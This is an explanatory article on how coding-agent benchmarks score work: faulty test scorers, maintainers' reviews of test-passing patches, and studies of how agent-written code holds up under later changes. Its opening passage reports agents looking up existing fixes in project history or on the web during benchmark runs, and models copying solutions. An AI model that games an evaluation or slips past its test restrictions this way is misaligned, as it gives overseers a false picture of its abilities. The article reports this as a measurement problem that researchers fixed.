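OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, found that agents with command-line access could look up existing fixes during the run, either in a project's history or on the web. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS now gives the agent a fresh copy of the repository without its history, restores the history only for grading, and blocks access to GitHub, where the projects are published.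 CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways around these restrictions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A copied fix is usually correct, so the scorer is right to pass the code. The mistake comes when people read the pass as evidence that the agent can solve such problems itself. More thorough tests would not prevent this, so CAIS changed the agent's environment instead of the tests.

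OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and in July 2026 withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among those.

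Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers and agents who reviewed the tasks disagreed most about thin tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. Datacurve, which promotes its own benchmark as an improvement, had complained about SWE-bench Pro's verdicts in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that about a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong.

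### Testing the scorer

A scorer is a program, and its developers can test it like any other, by running it on work whose quality they already know. To the two usual controls, the reference solution and the idle agent, *Veritas* adds four more. In the archive case, they would be:

- **Near-misses.** Deliberately wrong solutions that fall just short must fail. The command that drops Markdown files would expose the gap in the six tests.
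- **Valid alternatives.** Correct solutions that differ from the reference solution must pass, including the command that uses the error channel.
- **A deleted check.** If someone removes test 3, which protects existing documents, a command that overwrites them should start to pass. If no control run changes its result, the collection of controls is too weak to show whether test 3 works.
- **Repetition.** Three runs of everything must give the same results.

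These additions find many faults that the usual two controls miss. *Veritas* applied the full set to 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the scorer behaved correctly on 89. On 33 tasks it rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught 53% of the near-misses for those tasks. On the other 24, the correct outcome left the database unchanged, so an idle agent matched it. The scorer never rejected a valid alternative, but the alternatives differed little from the reference solution. For example, one added a step that only reads data. An agent that solves the task very differently would be a harder test.

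Datacurve's DeepSWE uses hand-written tests designed to accept any working implementation, and *Veritas* rates them the strongest it examined. On 36 of 106 tasks, the scorer still gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes missing. Some of those blocks may not have affected the program's behaviour, so this count may overstate the problem. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, one scorer checked five totals in a batch of transactions but not which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned them all to "unknown customer".

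Control runs need checking too, because a damaged solution can still be correct. *Veritas* cut short or corrupted the reference solutions to 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, producing 133 variants, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, and the other ten were false passes.

Developers can also write a second scorer independently and compare its results with the first one's, as Zhu and colleagues did after collecting their runs. Disagreements point to a fault in one of the scorers, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, since both developers may have misread the task in the same way.

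Other methods examine the benchmark's design. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* offers a checklist. Under it, a scorer that compares final states should accept every state that success could produce, check data that the agent should leave alone, and require a state too complex to reach by a trivial change. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the scoring of seven. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. Its scorer had counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Fixing this and one other flaw removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate of agents' performance.

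Newer audits leave more of the reading to models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses language models to compare the parts of each task and report contradictions, and also runs some fixed checks. Such reports need filtering. The model that *Veritas* used to audit Agents' Last Exam produced 723 complaints, and only 158 survived a second model's attempts to refute them. The researchers could turn 70 of the complaints into solutions to run, and running them confirmed 36 complaints and refuted two. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks.

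### Stricter and looser checks

Fixing one type of error can create the other. Test 4 in the archive case requires the line "Imported 3, skipped 1". If the test compares the whole output with that line, it rejects a correct command that also prints a progress message. If it checks only for the numbers 3 and 1, it accepts a command that prints "Imported 1, skipped 3".

WebArena's text matching wrongly failed agents in Dong and colleagues' sample. It also ignored surplus text, so an agent could pass by adding irrelevant material to its answer.

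The two errors can hide each other in an average. Let T be the share of runs in which the agent really does the task, b the share of good work that the scorer rejects, and a the share of bad work that it accepts. The reported pass rate is then

P = T(1 − b) + (1 − T)a.

With T = 60%, b = 10% and a = 15%, the scorer rejects six good runs and accepts six bad ones out of every 100. The reported rate is exactly 60%, although 12 verdicts are wrong. These errors still distort comparisons between agents. If two agents have the same error rates, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, so a real lead of ten points appears as 7.5. If the rates differ, for instance because one agent usually prints error messages somewhere the tests don't check, the worse agent can score higher.

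A better check often avoids the trade-off. Test 4 could look for the expected line anywhere in the output, which would accept the progress message and still reject the swapped numbers. The author can also add the missing detail to the instruction, such as the name of the function the tests import. This makes the test fair but takes a design decision away from the agent.

Whether scorers tend to be too lenient or too strict seems to depend on whether their author had a reference solution. In the official scorers that *Veritas* audited, mostly programs written by humans, leniency was the more common fault. The scorers that *Veritas* generated automatically were too strict on Terminal-Bench, where they rejected 97% of idle runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A human author normally has a reference solution and notices at once if the tests reject it, whereas the model writing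 a scorer for *Veritas* never sees one.

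## What maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

A project's maintainers have to read, explain and change the code they accept, so they judge a pull request on more than whether it passes its tests. A pull request is mergeable if they would accept it into the main code without further work. METR has twice compared test results with this standard, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

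### A first comparison on 18 issues

In August 2025 METR gave 18 issues from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent did not see the tests those developers had written, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution on GitHub.

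The agent's solutions passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then checked one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 could be merged without changes.

| Fault | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
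| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 (of 9 that needed it) | 3 |
| Formatting, style-rule or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Submissions that passed the tests and those that failed both averaged three of the four faults other than core functionality. In this small sample, passing the tests did not predict how many of those four faults a submission had.

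One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that the computer stores in several parts. The human developers had written 26 thorough tests for it, and METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to theirs. But the agent did not use an existing library function for counting such characters, added redundant type checks, and produced inadequate tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

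Across all 15 submissions, the average estimate was 42 minutes. For the four that passed the tests, it was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers took per issue. These estimates are very rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's work with the human solution, without asking the original developers.

This early result rests on only four reviewed submissions that had passed the tests. None was mergeable, which is compatible with a true mergeable rate of up to about 60%. The reviewers knew they were looking at an agent's work, and no human submissions went through the same review. Both projects are also large and mature, with strict standards for documentation and style. METR expects that agents may do better on projects with less strict standards.

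### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-benchVerified. Two maintain scikit-learn (machine learning), one maintains Sphinx (documentation generation), and one maintains pytest (testing). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The other 31 are apparently failed patches that METR included as a check on the tests.

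The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable.

METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and knowing might well have changed their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons given ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". But most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale, validation beyond the automatic checks, and someone who would take responsibility for the code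 after the merge. A blind review leaves out most of these and deals mainly with the code.

The blinding was imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised the style of AI-written code or remembered a human patch that their project had merged.

### The human baseline

Reviewers are inconsistent, so a maintainer who rejects an agent's patch might have rejected a good human patch too. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers knew that some submissions came from humans, but not that these had already been merged. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

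METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

To see what this division assumes, let q be the share of a model's patches that really are mergeable. Suppose that maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches and never accept a bad one. The merge rate they produce is then

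m = 0.68q, so q = m / 0.68.

If maintainers sometimes accept bad patches too, the adjustment overstates q, the share of agent patches that are good. If they accept 10% of bad patches, for example, a merge rate of 34% implies q = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41% instead of 50%. The adjustment also overstates q if some of the human patches no longer meet their project's standards, because the maintainers were then right to reject them. It understates q if the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason.

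The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers' other answers suggest that they mostly disagreed over finishing touches. On average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of those patches at 80% or more.

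### How large the gap is

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the reviews. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

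METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This makes the gap look too large if the tests reject a lot of good work, and OpenAI's audit gives some reason to worry that they do. In METR's own small check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results, although METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random.

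The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, the difference between them could come from the projects' standards or from how strict each reviewer was. The standard error of 2.7 doesn't reflect how much the result depends on the choice of maintainers, because METR calculated it by resampling only the patches.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would accept the code. These estimates rely heavily on extrapolation because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

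### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, so not all of them were about style.

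The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model failed the tests, Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. The last three models passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 tasks, so the test results show almost none of these differences between them.

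Better functional tests could have caught many of the bugs and much of the damage to other code, but not verbosity, ignored conventions or missing documentation. A linter, a program that checks code against formatting and style rules, finds many such faults in seconds, and many projects run one on every pull request. In the August study, three of the four submissions that passed the tests had faults of this kind, even though METR had told the agent to run any linting steps the project had. Other faults are harder to detect automatically. For example, a reviewer has to know that the library already has a counting function, and see that it fits, to object that the agent should have used it.

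The complaint about verbosity needs qualifying for newer models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which METR's reviewers had found missing in August 2025.

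Goel and colleagues also removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests, counting the block as unnecessary if the tests still passed. About 11% of the agents' code on SWE-bench Verified was unnecessary, compared with 14% of the developers'. Developers had less unnecessary code than agents under a second measure, but that measure favours them because it also counted code as necessary if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the human patch. On DeepSWE's longer tasks, where agents build whole features, most of the extra edits were code, but the agents' share of unnecessary code was still close to the developers'.

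This method measures whether code is needed, not whether it is well written. It would classify the agent's custom counting code in the string task as necessary because the function stops working without it, but a maintainer would still ask the agent to remove that code.

Some of what maintainers reject in everyday work can't show up in METR's studies, because every SWE-bench task starts from a problem that a project's maintainers decided was worth fixing. An agent that picks its own problems doesn't get that help. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, reports that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem that nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of its cause.

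### One attempt and no feedback

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompting could have removed many of the quality problems. Human developers usually revise their code after review, and the 47 human patches were the versions the projects finally merged, so the study compares the agents' first drafts with finished human work. A fairer comparison would give agents and humans the same comments and measure how long each took to get a patch accepted.

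Feedback seems to help agents. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents responded to reviewers' requests and moved towards what the reviewers expected. If one round of comments would have removed most of the faults in METR's study, closing the gap would take a few minutes of a maintainer's time per patch. That is still a burden. Lamb's project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and Lamb notes that creating one now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

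Two other features of the setup could have made the maintainers reject more patches. They had no continuous integration, the automatic system that runs a project's tests and linter on each pull request, so they had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed a set of tests. The issues were also old, so the maintainers were judging code against a version of the project that was long out of date. Both features applied to the human patches too, so the adjustment should remove part of their effect.

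Two other choices favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem that would have needed fixing in all four passing submissions in the August study. It also deleted leftover debugging files from the patches before review.

The human patches in the March sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. None of the passing submissions in August was mergeable, while the March reviewers would have merged more than half after adjustment. The difference could come from chance, the size of the tasks, the newer models or the waived requirement for tests, and the two studies can't separate these explanations.

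### Whether merge rates had stopped rising

The models in the March study came out over about 15 months, so METR also fitted a straight line to each set of scores to compare how fast they improved. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. When it kept only models that were the best available at release, which left out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

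Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that merge rates had not risen since early 2025, and that language models had therefore not improved at programming for more than a year. The post fits a rising line, a single step up at the end of 2024, and a constant to the merge rates of four of the five models, then uses each to predict the fifth, repeating this for every model. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

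The constant does predict best, but these numbers can't support the conclusion. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, and differences that small mean very little with five data points. With so little data, a constant often predicts best because it has only one number to estimate. The constant also beat the step, so taking the result at face value would also mean that there was no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large one.

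The merge rate is also a coarse measure of progress. It doesn't rise when a model goes from writing code that doesn't work to writing working code in a poor style, because the maintainer rejects both. Claude Opus 4 made a lot of this kind of progress. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in the series, so any weakness in its code quality may reflect the company's choices at the time rather than the general trend.

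In a postscript, Entropic Thoughts accepts that models released after the study may have been better, and points out that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. This lack of data matters more than the dispute over the line, because all five models in the study are now well out of date.

The evidence on newer models is less direct, but most of it points to improvement. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* says that newer models appear to speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that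 AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. However, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) reports that even the most capable models struggled with a benchmark graded against maintainers' own criteria, which is the closest thing to a later test of mergeability.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the March study, argues that even a tenfold gap does not last long because AI capabilities double every three to six months, The Decoder reports. At that pace, the roughly sevenfold gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon would close in 8 to 17 months, assuming that the horizon measured by maintainers grows as fast as the one measured by tests. METR's data are far too noisy to show whether it does.

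### Whether human conventions will keep their value

Some of the faults that maintainers reject in these studies may stop mattering, though the discussion so far has treated the maintainer's standard as the right one. Many conventions exist because people forget things, type slowly and are expensive to employ. METR raises the possibility that documentation, formatting, tests and tidy code will matter less once AI systems do the software engineering, since they have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory, and their labour is cheap.

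METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because these qualities seem useful to anyone working on a project as it becomes larger and more complex. METR adds in the March study that open-source standards may change as agents write and review more of the code, which would make the judgments of today's maintainers a less reliable measure.

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues instead in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents can already take over every purpose of human review for routine changes, including enforcing conventions such as consistent naming, idiomatic code and documentation. People would still approve high-risk changes and new architecture. If he is right, many of the quality problems that METR's maintainers found are easy to fix, and a second agent could remove them before any person looked at the patch.

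The argument is less convincing about whether the code works. One of Monperrus's main pieces of evidence is that agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but METR's maintainers found that some patches that passed those tests didn't fix the problem, and rejected them. Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. Lamb doesn't know of any valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

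Agents already handle much of the follow-up work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 agent pull requests merged into popular open-source projects and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix, so maintainers also let faults through. The same agent that made the original change supplied 69.6% of the fixes. Faulty merges may be becoming easier to live with, but this figure doesn't show how much harder the surrounding code made each fix. If badly structured code slows agents down as it does people, the maintainers' objections will still matter when no human reads the code.

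## How agent-written code holds up under later changes

A maintainer who objects to untidy code is partly predicting that it will be hard to change later. Researchers can test this prediction by making the later change. If agents fail more often or spend more when they build on certain code, that code is less maintainable, whatever a reviewer thinks of its style. *SWE-CI*, the benchmark of successive changes mentioned earlier, cites estimates that such maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

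### One program built in stages

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, make agents live with their own design decisions. They wrote 36 problems by hand and divided them into 196 checkpoints, between three and eight per problem. At the first checkpoint the agent builds a small program from nothing, and at each later one it extends that program to meet a new specification. A run goes like this:

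1. The harness starts a fresh container and gives the agent the first specification. This describes only how the program must behave when someone runs it or sends it a request. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures.
2. The agent works for up to two hours. It sees the examples in the specification but none of the tests.
3. The harness runs the hidden tests and measures the quality of the code. The agent doesn't learn the results.
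4. The harness starts a new container with the same workspace and gives the agent the next specification. It does not pass on the earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out from the code how its own program works.

These rules are meant to leave the design to the agent. A prescribed function name or a visible test could reveal part of a good structure, and replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between checkpoints would remove the effects of its earlier choices.

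One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files and looks for exact text or regular expressions (text patterns with wildcards). The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires searching by code structure, with placeholders that can stand for any expression. The fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

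An agent that writes Python-specific logic into its search loop finishes the first checkpoint quickly and passes its tests. It then has to rework the loop at the second and fifth checkpoints, while an agent that gave each language its own small module only has to add modules. The third checkpoint is a bigger problem for a tool built entirely around text patterns, because text patterns can't represent the structure of code. In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with separate branches for each kind of rule inside one loop.

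### Erosion and verbosity

To measure this kind of decay, Orlanski and colleagues start from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. In ordinary code it is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, so a function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1. They weight each function by its complexity and its length:

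mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Take an invented program with three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
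| Read rules | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print matches | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/152, or about 0.79. The threshold can make the measure change abruptly. If the agent splits the search function into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, although the program has the same decision points as before.

The other measure covers wasted code:

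verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. An automatic checker flags wasteful lines using 137 patterns, such as a variable used only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

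### Decline from checkpoint to checkpoint

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 agents. The best, based on GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints, where solving one also required passing every test from earlier checkpoints. No agent completed a whole problem. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

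In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources. The program's main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a handwritten loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

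For comparison with human code, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each one's history. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agent code and 0.34 in the repositories, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in agent code and 0.19 in the repositories. Agent code also got worse faster, with erosion rising about five times as much per checkpoint as it did per sampled commit in the repositories, and verbosity nearly seven times as much.

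This comparison is uneven. A checkpoint adds a whole set of features to a young program, while many of the human repositories are mature libraries that change in small steps. The researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the checker is likely to find more matches in agents' code. Some duplication is also deliberate. The machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.45 for verbosity, about the same as the agents, because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each type of model. Human projects often decline too, with verbosity rising in 68% of the repositories that had enough history to measure.

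A fairer test would have agents and people build the same features in the same order. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes such a design, in which agents re-implement a project's historical commits and the researchers compare how fast signs of poor maintainability grow from release to release.

Asking for better code helps at the start. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that lists bad habits to avoid and another that makes the agent plan before it writes. In their abstract, they report reductions of up to a third, which fits verbosity, but their detailed results show a much larger effect on erosion. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21.

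The prompts mostly didn't slow the decline, which continued at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run when it had the list. Both prompts also raised costs, by 12% on average. With the list, GPT 5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models write less redundant code, but they are hardly better at completing the checkpoints. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, showed these results on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

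| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

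GPT 6 Astra's best verbosity is below the average for the human repositories, but its erosion is well above theirs. Astra solved 32 checkpoints and GPT 5.5 solved 29. Raising the effort setting reduced erosion for both Astra and Opus 5.5, though Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

Strict scores have barely moved, even though the same families of models have come close to the maximum on other coding benchmarks. One possible explanation is that the tests reject some valid work. They check edge cases that the agent has to infer from the specification, and in the code-search problem, one rule about the order of results appears only in an example. If the tests wrongly reject one detail, that failure also counts against every later checkpoint.

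The leaderboard gives averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as a run goes on. A little evidence comes from HumanLayer, a company that sells tools for supervising coding agents. *Dex Horthy* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation's profile of the company's founder, reports that HumanLayer ran six of the problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. Fable and Sol each passed 10 checkpoints under the strict rule, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. Every model accumulated defects as the problems continued. Horthy does not consider the test large enough to be statistically conclusive.

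### Whether the measures predict trouble

High erosion matters only if it makes later work harder. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether it does by correlating several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the agent's pass rate and cost at the next.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
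| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Total lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no relationship with later failure. It accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost (the squared correlation), compared with 25% for a plain count of lines. Moving the complexity threshold to 8 or 12, or changing how the formula uses length, did not make erosion a good predictor.

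The line count is a weak measure of quality too. A long program takes an agent more work to read even if the code is excellent, and programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may also be the hardest. But erosion also rises towards the end of a problem. If late checkpoints are harder, that alone should have produced some correlation between erosion and failure, so the near absence of one is more informative.

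The prompts provide another test because they changed the code's quality while the problems stayed the same. If erosion made programs much harder to extend, halving it should have helped agents pass later checkpoints or pass them at lower cost, but strict scores fell on average and costs rose. The prompts may have hidden a benefit of lower erosion by doing harm in other ways, such as distracting the agent from correctness. Even so, neither test gives much reason to think erosion predicts trouble for the next agent. So far, it mainly describes how the code looks, at least over runs of up to eight checkpoints.

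### Replaying the history of real projects

Other benchmarks take their sequences of changes from existing software. Each of the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* runs from one point in a repository's history to another an average of 233 days and 71 commits later. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) groups a project's history into milestones that depend on one another, and the agent works through them in order. According to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates in that benchmark fall from 80% to 38% when agents build on their own code.

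These requirements came from real users and developers, which makes them more realistic than invented specifications. Orlanski and colleagues object that people made the early design decisions in these codebases, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own. Models may also have seen public repositories in training. Commit histories test whether an agent can maintain an established project, while SlopCodeBench tests whether the code an agent builds holds up under later changes.

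In both kinds of benchmark, the pass rate may fall because the agent's earlier code makes later changes harder, or because the later tasks are harder in themselves. To tell which, researchers need to run the same later task from different starting code.

### The same task from human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each task, they emptied the functions it would later involve, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version if it passed all the tests of the old behaviour and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own.

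Four models and four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. The agent did worse on agent-written code in 12, equally well in one and better in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the other large differences mean little. On FeatBench, a set of tasks that add features, only 16 tasks were comparable across the models, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there is a difference of two tasks.

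The pooled results are more convincing. Patel and colleagues found 454 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64.3% of them it was the attempt that started from human code. Because they ran each attempt only once, chance would produce many such cases, but it would favor human and agent code about equally often.

They then looked for features of the code that predicted which attempt would succeed. Standard measures such as cyclomatic complexity were mostly not predictive. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors. For example, human-written code might reject an empty name with an error where the agent's version silently accepts it. If no existing test tries an empty name, both versions pass, and the difference matters only when the next change depends on it.

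Memorization could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI found that models had seen projects' original fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, and a model that has seen a fix may apply it more easily to the code it was written for.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. They had agents attempt each later task both on code containing the developers' earlier changes and on code containing the agent's. They first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the earlier tests still passed, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. Any other failure of an earlier test therefore came from the agent's code.

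One sequence of tasks comes from a Python library that reads lists of code changes. The agent's first change split the input into lines incorrectly and failed the tests, which the agent could not see. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The drop appeared in all ten combinations of five coding systems and two models. On the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. When success also required passing all earlier tests, the gap widened to 14.0 points.

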